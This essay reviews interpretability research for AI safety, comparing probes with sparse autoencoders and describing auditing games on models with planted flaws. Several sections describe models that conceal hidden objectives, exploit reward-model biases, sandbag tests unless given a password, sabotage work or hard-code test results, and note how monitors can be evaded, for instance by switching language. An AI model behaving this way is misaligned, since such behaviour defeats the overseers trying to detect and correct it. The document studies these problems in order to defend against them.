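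They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a method scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such tests became much harder when the text was translated into French or its language was changed in other ways. This feature's AUC fell to 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase at all. A user could therefore evade an alarm based on such a feature by switching languages.

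An earlier report from Anthropic had found that sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage when they used every token of a prompt instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues' first results seemed to confirm this. On 60 of their datasets, using every token raised the share on which sparse autoencoders won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. When the probes also used the whole prompt, sparse autoencoders won on only 8.7% of the datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same work, the researchers write that promising results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a strong alternative. This discouraged them because they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

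They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. This bears on the possible objection that they tested immature technology.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection in *AxBench*. They used the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, at two layers of each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features. This should have favoured sparse autoencoders, since every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. The test examples included difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

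For steering, another language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent and relevant response that ignores the concept gets 0. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
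| LoRA (a cheap form of further training) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The gap between the two sparse autoencoder rows is the most important result here for internal records. Detection rises from 0.695 to 0.917 when the feature is chosen using labelled examples rather than its written label. The dictionaries often contained a usable feature, but selecting by label picked a different one. Language models write these labels after looking at the text on which a feature is active, and Wu and colleagues say the results partly reflect the limits of that process. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a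 feature that picks out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but is labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who relied on a log of such labels would sometimes be misled about what the features detect.

The linear probe is among the best detectors in the table and nearly the worst at steering. So a direction that reveals a concept may have little to do with how the model uses that concept. This hardly matters if the probe is only used as an alarm, but it does if someone cites the probe to explain why the model acted as it did.

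In the last row, a classifier that counts the words in a passage, without using the model's activations, came within 0.03 of the best method. Text written by a language model to illustrate a concept probably uses telltale words more often than ordinary text would, so the task may have been too easy to show what internal access adds. Even so, the test provides little evidence for the value of examining a model's internals.

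Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised method, steering came close to the benchmark's reference performance for LoRA. This large improvement supports the suspicion that bad labels were much of the problem. But LoRA scored well below plain prompting in the original table. The improvement also depends on supervision, and much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they find features without it.

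### Harmful intent, and a change of plan at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported results on a task that a safety team might face. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect users' harmful intent from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks, passages designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. They tested the probes on different collections of prompts, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. The test set also contained innocent prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

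An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder was much worse. Probes that combined several features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Training the sparse autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUC on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower than that of the probe trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information the probe needed before any features were selected.

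Sparse autoencoders did help the team find flaws in the training data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, and all the questions in the data were in the harmless half. The team corrected this and similar flaws before the main comparison, so the ordinary probe also benefited from what the sparse autoencoder had revealed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this tilts the comparison somewhat against sparse autoencoders, though they think they might have found the flaws in other ways.

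Even a detector with an AUC of 0.999 can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that one in 10,000 prompts is harmful, and that the detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million prompts, it would raise 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and a second check would be needed to tell them apart.

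More fundamentally, the harmful intent being detected is the user's. Critch and Krueger wanted to detect undesirable patterns in the system's own cognition, and a probe that recognises a request for a weapon provides little evidence of whether the model is planning anything. Smith and colleagues mention work closer to that purpose, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, on detecting deceptive behaviour. Linear probes also did better than sparse autoencoders in that work.

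The team announced that it would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Besides the harmful-intent experiment, it cited the results of Kantamneni and of Wu, a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and known defects such as features that miss cases they should cover. The team argued that if the technique were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to think of tasks where it outperforms other methods. The evidence is not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the harmful-intent experiment and the one with 113 datasets.

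The team made this decision because its expectations of interpretability had changed. One earlier goal was to find the true set of concepts that a model uses. Smith and colleagues doubted that current sparse autoencoders come close to this, and were not sure that such a set exists. They proposed the more pragmatic standard that a method which will eventually help with hard safety problems should already let people do something they could not do before. They planned to spend more time comparing models and studying both models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive and models that reason at length before answering. They kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among several, and expected further work on the method's defects to be worthwhile.

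Sam Marks, who had worked on circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, objected to the inference from the probing experiments. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder, one that split activations into understandable features and left nothing out, might not produce better probes. The experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the features are. He seems right about this, and Smith and colleagues say they became less sure that an ideal sparse autoencoder should have won. But his objection does not make sparse autoencoders better monitors, and somebody choosing a monitor needs to know which method works before knowing why.

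### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

All of these comparisons ask whether features are useful. A separate group of tests asks whether they reflect anything the model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, after replacing those weights with random numbers. They scored each feature by how well a description of it predicted where it was active in new text. One language model wrote the description from examples, and a model then used it to make the predictions. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. As a control, the researchers replaced the original trained model's input with random noise, so that the same word no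 longer had the same starting activations each time. Scores then fell almost to chance.

In a similar check on a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random weights. The two results are compatible, because Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models than in their largest. The earlier, reassuring result may therefore not hold for larger commercial models.

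It may seem impossible for a random network to have interpretable features, but a simplified version of their explanation shows why it can. Let *z* be a list of which words or topics are present, with most entries zero, and let the columns of a matrix *D* be the directions that represent them. The input is then *x* = *Dz*. A layer with random weights *W* turns this into

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but the sparse list *z* is the same, so a sparse autoencoder can find it again. A description such as "active on Korean text" may be entirely accurate, but the network only passed along structure that was already in the language. Real layers are also nonlinear, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear networks may even make their inputs look sparser.

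A plausible description of a feature is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training produced the feature or that the model relies on it. Heap and colleagues are careful not to claim more than this. They found that features in the random networks tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, a difference the scores had missed. To show that a feature matters, researchers have to change it and see what the model does. Bricken and colleagues did this by removing the Arabic feature, and Lindsey and colleagues did it by swapping Texas for California.

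Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

Probes have the same weakness. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently meaningful activity because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers compare every finding with what the same method produces on randomised copies of the network. If *B* is the number of random copies and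 *m* is how many of them do at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *m*) / (*B* + 1)

estimates how surprising the result would be if training had made no difference.

They applied this to BERT, an older language model, with probes that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish the trained model from 20 random copies at any layer. This is probably because a probe can detect words such as "terrible" in activations that a random network has merely passed along. The test was strict because, with 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one copy matches the trained model, *p* rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trained model's advantage also grew in later layers, so training had probably contributed something,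 which a test with more copies might confirm.

A company that only wants to catch dangerous requests can use a probe that works by recognising words, but a record of the model's internal reasoning requires more. If a probe does equally well on a copy of the model with random weights, it is monitoring the text and not the model's reasoning about the text. None of the near-perfect results on harmful intent shows which of these the probe was monitoring.

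### Concepts nobody thought to name

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept most of the negative results but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. In each of the failed tasks, they point out, the researcher names a concept first and then tries to detect it, steer towards it or remove it. There are many good ways to do that, and a sparse autoencoder is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction loses information. In the successes they cite, researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the concepts themselves, such as which properties of a headline predict how many readers click on it, or what a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. Researchers cannot answer such questions with a probe, because they would have to label examples of a concept before thinking of it.

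This distinction matters for the unrecognised dangers that worried Critch and Krueger. Researchers could use sparse autoencoders to find a suspicious pattern, then use probes to monitor for it.

Sparse autoencoders still have to be better at discovery than the alternatives, and the evidence that they are is weaker than Peng and colleagues' examples suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to find flaws in two datasets. In one, AI-written text usually ended with a full stop, while human text more often ended with a space. In the other, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, many labels were wrong. These resemble the discoveries Peng and colleagues have in mind, but Kantamneni and colleagues then reached the same conclusions with an ordinary probe. With the first dataset, for instance, the probe was most active on punctuation when they ran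 it over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. By then they knew what to look for, which made the second search easier. A fair test would give two teams the same model and different tools, and tell neither what was wrong with the model.

### Whose success is a working probe?

On this evidence, the aim of internal records is partly met. In trials, probes detect some harmful patterns when people know what to look for, and they do so more reliably than sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues expected that developers could already use probes for cheap monitoring of their most advanced models. Sparse autoencoders have also found some commercial use. In a 2025 report that Méloux and colleagues cite, the interpretability company Goodfire describes deploying probes built on sparse autoencoder features at the Japanese technology company Rakuten to detect personal information. This is useful, but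 personal information in a text is even further from an undesirable pattern of thought than harmful intent is.

Mechanistic interpretability deserves only modest credit for the probes. Researchers were training them on language models years before ARCHES, and fitting one doesn't require understanding a circuit. Marks goes further, arguing that a probe used purely as a classifier should count as a rival to interpretability, since its user never examines the direction it has found. By that standard, each test in which a probe does better is evidence that people can manage without interpretability. The field still seems to have contributed something, because its researchers ran many of the tests that established how well probes work, though mainly to find out whether more ambitious methods could beat them.

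Marks thinks interpretability has its best chance where people know what they are worried about but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model might always give the answer its user believes to be correct. If the users in the training data are always right, this model behaves exactly like one that reports its own beliefs, and labels based on behaviour cannot teach a probe to separate the two. A person who could read the features might still be able to tell them apart. Marks and his colleagues had tried something similar on a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features that looked related to gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession, and the classifier relied on gender less. They later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks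 concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that the method would work on a harder one.

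## Audits of models with planted flaws

The most demanding aim in ARCHES is for developers to determine, before release, that a system is not both misaligned and prepotent. A method for doing this is hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows for certain what is wrong with the model. Researchers therefore train a known flaw into a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. They call the exercise an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can give investigators different tools and count how many find it with each.

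These audits cover only part of what Critch and Krueger wanted. None of the altered models is close to prepotent, and most of the planted flaws are undesirable behaviors such as flattery, whereas ARCHES reserves "misaligned" for systems that humanity could not survive.

### A model with a hidden objective

Sam Marks, who had questioned what the probing experiments showed about sparse autoencoders, was first author of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The target in its auditing game was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. If a reward model favours recipes that contain chocolate, for example, a language model can raise its score by adding chocolate to every recipe. The objective produced dozens of odd behaviours, including adding chocolate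 to every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* (2026). The red team that made the model also trained it to conceal the objective.

Each of these habits looks like a harmless oddity by itself. To win, auditors had to discover why the model had all of them.

Three of the four blind teams found the model's objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Teams did so partly by looking at which sparse autoencoder features were active, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). But Marks and colleagues also used techniques that need only text. In user persona sampling, for example, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, which may reveal things the model has learned to hide as the assistant.

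The result shows that skilled people can find a concealed objective without knowing in advance what it is. It is much weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders, because four teams are too few to separate the effect of a tool from the skill of the people using it.

### Agents that can play again

Unlike people, AI agents can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

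The researchers found that interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data, which finds text by its meaning, were key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. The agents' results are better evidence for interpretability than the human game, because the researchers could compare many attempts. However, the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so the results may overstate the value of the tools they chose. One of the two key tools, the search of the training data, also doesn't examine the model's internals.

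Two other agents in the project relied on the models' behaviour. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with that behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

Anthropic later tried the hidden-objective game with natural language autoencoders. In this method, which its inventors describe on the Transformer Circuits Thread, one language model turns activations into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from it. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that agents using the tool won 12–15% of their games. That is four to five times the baseline rate, which must have been about 3%, but the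 agents still lost most of their games.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained one small set of extra weights, an adapter, that makes such models describe their own behaviour when asked. A public replica of the hidden-objective model described 16 of 52 odd behaviours with the adapter and two without it. But it never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, so an auditor who relied on the adapter would have learned about some of the behaviours but not the objective behind them.

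### Fifty-six flawed models

A tool may do well on one model because of some peculiarity in how the red team made that model. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents about it, then used a milder or a stricter method to train the model not to admit it. They report in their post about the benchmark that models trained on documents admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this last step, and on about 2% after the stricter version.

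An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many automatic prompts | No | 58.0% |
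| User persona sampling with many automatic prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many automatic prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. The agent used both techniques poorly on its own, so they helped only when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for them.

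Tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against admitting their flaws. On models given the stricter training, the tools lowered it by more than three percentage points. A tool can lower the success rate by giving the agent false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have.

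Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model, but they helped considerably with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoder features related to AI governance and regulation, it succeeded in eight, because it could use the features to decide what to ask about. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two techniques that rely only on questioning the model.

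In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming. The model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results, but agents asked general questions about coding and missed this flaw. Some of the failure was therefore due to the agents rather than the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that better agents may narrow this gap.

Questioning also had limits. Text completion with automatic prompts succeeded over 80% of the time on models trained on documents, perhaps because it resembles how those models learned the behaviour. But on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate for this group was 22.2%.

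Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their adapter on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best tool that uses internals. The adapter's lead shrinks to about one point if text completion achieves the 58.0% in Sheshadri and colleagues' figures. The adapter may be more valuable where an auditor would not know what to type. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that complied with harmful requests in a cipher but behaved normally in plain text. The adapter revealed the missing refusals at least once in seven of them, although it never mentioned a cipher. Using the adapter requires access to the weights, but the auditor reads only the model's description of itself and learns nothing about how it computes.

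### Telling flawed models from sound ones

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to identify it, so the benchmark does not test for false alarms. Marks and colleagues' earlier game did not test for them either. A developer deciding whether to release a model does not know whether there is anything to find, and cannot use a method that reports a flaw in every model.

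*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include models without the planted flaw. The flaw was sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform but had distracting habits. A blue team had 160 person-hours to determine which models were sandbagging.

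The blue team classified one model correctly, missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts misled the team because the distracting habits looked suspicious. Probes for deception did better, correctly pointing to a sandbagger across many tasks, but they also raised false alarms, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust them. The probes did not produce a usable verdict, though this is one of the few games in which reading a model's internals clearly worked better than questioning it.

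In a second phase, the blue team could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging, and the team classified only two of the five correctly. However, a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do may only need to remove the sandbagging, and training on worked examples can do that without anyone understanding the model's internals.

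Auditors did much better when the flawed models had not been trained to hide their flaws. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. A human auditor received these and two benign versions, along with an automated agent's reports on about 2,100 test conversations per model. Within two hours he classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

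The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually recognised the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of them into a report. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. He relied on what the models did and wrote, including their reasoning, and did not need their activations. Treutlein and colleagues say that models which passed off sabotage as honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

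### Why a planted flaw may be easier to read

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model a little more on a narrow set of examples, which can leave an unusually clear trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a way to isolate a planted behaviour from the difference between the altered model's weights and the original's. The method works because the change is concentrated in a dominant direction. A flaw that developed gradually, along with everything else the model learned, might not be concentrated in this way.

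Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained in each quirk with seven methods, adjusted so that the resulting models displayed it about equally often. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the data for a normal stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards.

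Activation oracles and three other techniques gave very different results depending on the training method, even when the strength of the quirk was roughly constant. Models trained in the realistic way were often among the hardest to read, and models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still. Sparse autoencoders produced so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison. These models had only about a billion weights, so the pattern may differ in commercial models. But the study weakens any claim that a good score on one set of planted flaws shows a tool is ready for real audits. Marks, who co-wrote every other audit described here, was not involved in this study.

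As a partial remedy, *How to train your model organism* (2026) offers criteria for judging how realistic an altered model is. Scores on these criteria correlate with how easy the models are to audit, but the paper does not show that one causes the other.

Sometimes the planted flaw barely appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor's failure to find a flaw in one of the other six may not mean that the auditing tools are inadequate.

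*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of planted and natural behaviour. In this study, tools for reading activations did not help agents predict a model's behaviour. An automated investigator looked for odd responses in ordinary use and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator changed the parameter names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30. Other agents then had to predict, from the original conversation, whether such an edit would change the response.

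Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders failed on natural errors, though all three had helped auditors in games with planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference arises because a planted flaw often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. If a model is hiding a secret word, that word may be active in its internals when nothing in the prompt has suggested it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't fit the prompt. The cause of a natural error is usually something already in the prompt, such as a parameter name. The tools generally detected both the cause and the error but not the link between them. Only 0.6% of the relevant outputs from the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated that one caused the other.

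Some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that began sandbagging on its own might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, at least for now.

### From finding a flaw to ruling one out

One argument for planting flaws is that auditors need known answers to measure how often they are wrong. Treutlein and colleagues needed them to learn that their agent's summaries missed two out of three saboteurs, and Sheshadri and colleagues needed them to learn that honesty steering makes audits worse. Karvonen and colleagues got known answers from natural behaviour instead, but this works only when someone can test the behaviour's cause by editing a prompt. Nobody can do that for a goal that a model conceals in every test, so there is no obvious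 substitute for planting such goals.

The reply justifies running the games. It does not justify treating a clean audit as proof of safety. Suppose that auditors catch the flaw in all *n* of the flawed models they examine. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Auditors caught all three of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models, but with only three models, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 63%. To bring that limit down to 1%, auditors would have to catch about 300 flawed models in a row. Even then, it would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, and nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of the flaws that future models might have.

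At realistic detection rates, passing an audit only modestly lowers the chance that a model is seriously flawed. If one model in ten has a serious flaw, and an audit finds 58% of such flaws and raises no false alarms, a model that passes still has a 4.5% chance of being seriously flawed (0.042 / 0.942). If the audit finds only 22%, about the average for the hardest group in AuditBench, the chance is 8%. Both chances are far too high to provide the high confidence ARCHES asks for about a danger that could end human society.

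Another limitation of the games is that the organisers know which flaw they planted but not whether the model has others. Running more games would not fix this. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults that Llama already had, so an agent could report a real problem and still lose. One of the two "benign" models in the sabotage game gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and both misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic had released. To test whether an audit can certify that a model has no serious flaw, researchers would need a model already known to have none.

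## Experiments in training models to be explainable

Unlike auditors, who have to work with a model as it is, developers could train a model to be easier to understand. ARCHES proposed making explainability an objective or constraint of training, and added that developers might change a system's architecture for the same purpose. Its example was 2018 work on image classifiers by Quanshi Zhang and colleagues, who added a term to the training loss. The term pushed each filter (a set of weights applied at every place in the image) in a network's upper layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head, without anyone having to label the parts.

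Most work in mechanistic interpretability, including its best-known methods, starts from a finished model instead of training one to be explainable. One of ARCHES's two authors came to think that this might be the wrong starting point.

### Krueger's objection to reverse engineering

In *Cars and Elephants*, Krueger (2022) imagines someone who wants a safe vehicle and has a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. She can repair the car or study the elephant until she can make it behave predictably. Krueger likens mechanistic interpretability to studying the elephant. He likens repairing the car to the approach he associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people build AI systems out of modules, probabilistic programs and formal methods.

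The argument depends on what Krueger called strong tractability, the condition that people can build interpretable systems at the level of artificial general intelligence without making them much less competitive. If so, he argued, intelligent behaviour must follow simple principles that people can recognise, and earlier AI research had suggested some of them. He saw no reason why extracting such principles from a neural network should be easier than designing a system around them. If there were no such principles, he did not expect reverse engineering to produce safe and competitive systems.

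Krueger wrote the post in about an hour and called the argument handwavy. He did not claim that Russell's approach was clearly better, and he allowed that interpretability might serve as an extra detector that catches some dangers but misses many. More fundamentally, he doubted that people could fully understand such advanced systems, even with the right tools and instructions. He added that a deployed system will probably use resources outside itself, much as people write things down to help their memory, so understanding the model alone would not be enough.

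He described himself as apparently the biggest sceptic of interpretability he had met among people working on existential safety. That one of the report's own authors doubted the programme less than two and a half years later counts against the idea that the field was carrying out a plan from ARCHES. He may not have changed his mind about transparency, though, because ARCHES had suggested both inspecting systems and building them to be explicable, and in his post he favours the second approach.

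### Four replies

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody has even a broken car. In his view, people study the elephant because they do not yet know the principles they would need to build an engine. He added that a system that reasons with symbols is safe only if the symbols mean what its designers intended, and that designers need interpretability to connect each symbol to the right structure in a neural network. Krueger answered that not knowing the principles also makes reverse engineering harder, because people then have to learn them from the tools. He also said that learning such principles was not the usual aim of mechanistic interpretability, and that people mainly hoped to catch a model doing something bad and then withhold it, build the next one differently, or train against whatever measure had caught it.

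Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on model internals at Redwood Research, thought that Krueger's target was really the complete reverse engineering of a model. He said that people could get some evidence of whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger called this almost trivially true and said they disagreed about how much evidence one could get. He suspected that people would need to understand even choices like that before they could determine that a model was lying. The sandbagging audit of 2025 partly supports each of them, since its deception probes provided real evidence but not enough for a usable verdict.

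Lawrence Chan, one of the people thanked in ARCHES, conceded that, as far as he knew, nobody had reverse engineered an algorithm from a large network that people could not have written more easily themselves. But he said that nobody knew how to write a program that does what GPT-3 does, either. He suggested that training might be a better way of searching for programs, in which case a network could contain a clean solution that people can read but would never have found. Chan also said that networks were turning out to be more interpretable than many had expected, and cited the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Krueger said he was "very unconvinced" by the results in the paper on that circuit.

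Neel Nanda similarly replied that an advanced system might consist of pieces that people can find and understand, yet be far too intricate for anyone to assemble by hand. Krueger agreed that interpretability is a matter of degree, but said that people could approach any degree of it from either direction. It may be easier to recognise a good circuit than to design one, but researchers still have to extract the circuit from the trained model.

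Within days Krueger restated the question in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*. He wrote that engineering starts with systems people understand and tries to make them more advanced, while reverse engineering starts with advanced systems and tries to understand them. In his view, engineering is better for safety and reverse engineering is better for competitiveness, and people can work from both ends. A commenter objected that even a carefully documented program has bugs its programmers did not foresee if it is large. Krueger replied that the main obstacle to both approaches might be whether people can take in a full explanation of something so complicated.

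Chan and Nanda seem right that reading and writing are different skills. The rule behind the indirect-object circuit fits in one sentence, but a language model has too many such behaviours for anyone to list and program. Developers could still build an understandable system without writing it by hand, by letting training find the program and restricting the search to programs that people can read. This is closer to what ARCHES proposed, and it is also a way to test strong tractability on a small scale.

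### Softmax linear units

Anthropic had tried this four months before Krueger's post. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, observed that they were the designers of their models as well as the reverse engineers, and could choose an architecture that made the second job easier. They changed the rule that turns neurons' inputs into activations. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is

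SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

where *x* is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. Softmax converts the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with by far the largest shares going to the largest values, and the rule multiplies each input by its share. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out nearly unchanged, whereas (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron therefore survives, while one that shares four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. The researchers hoped that this would discourage superposition and lead training to give more features their own neurons.

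With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, a common step that rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread. With this addition, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To measure interpretability, the researchers examined 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart at each of five model sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading passages that activated it strongly, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the shares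 were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

SoLU did help the researchers interpret neurons in a language model's earliest layers. They had previously understood almost nothing about these neurons, despite considerable effort. In the SoLU models they found, for instance, separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

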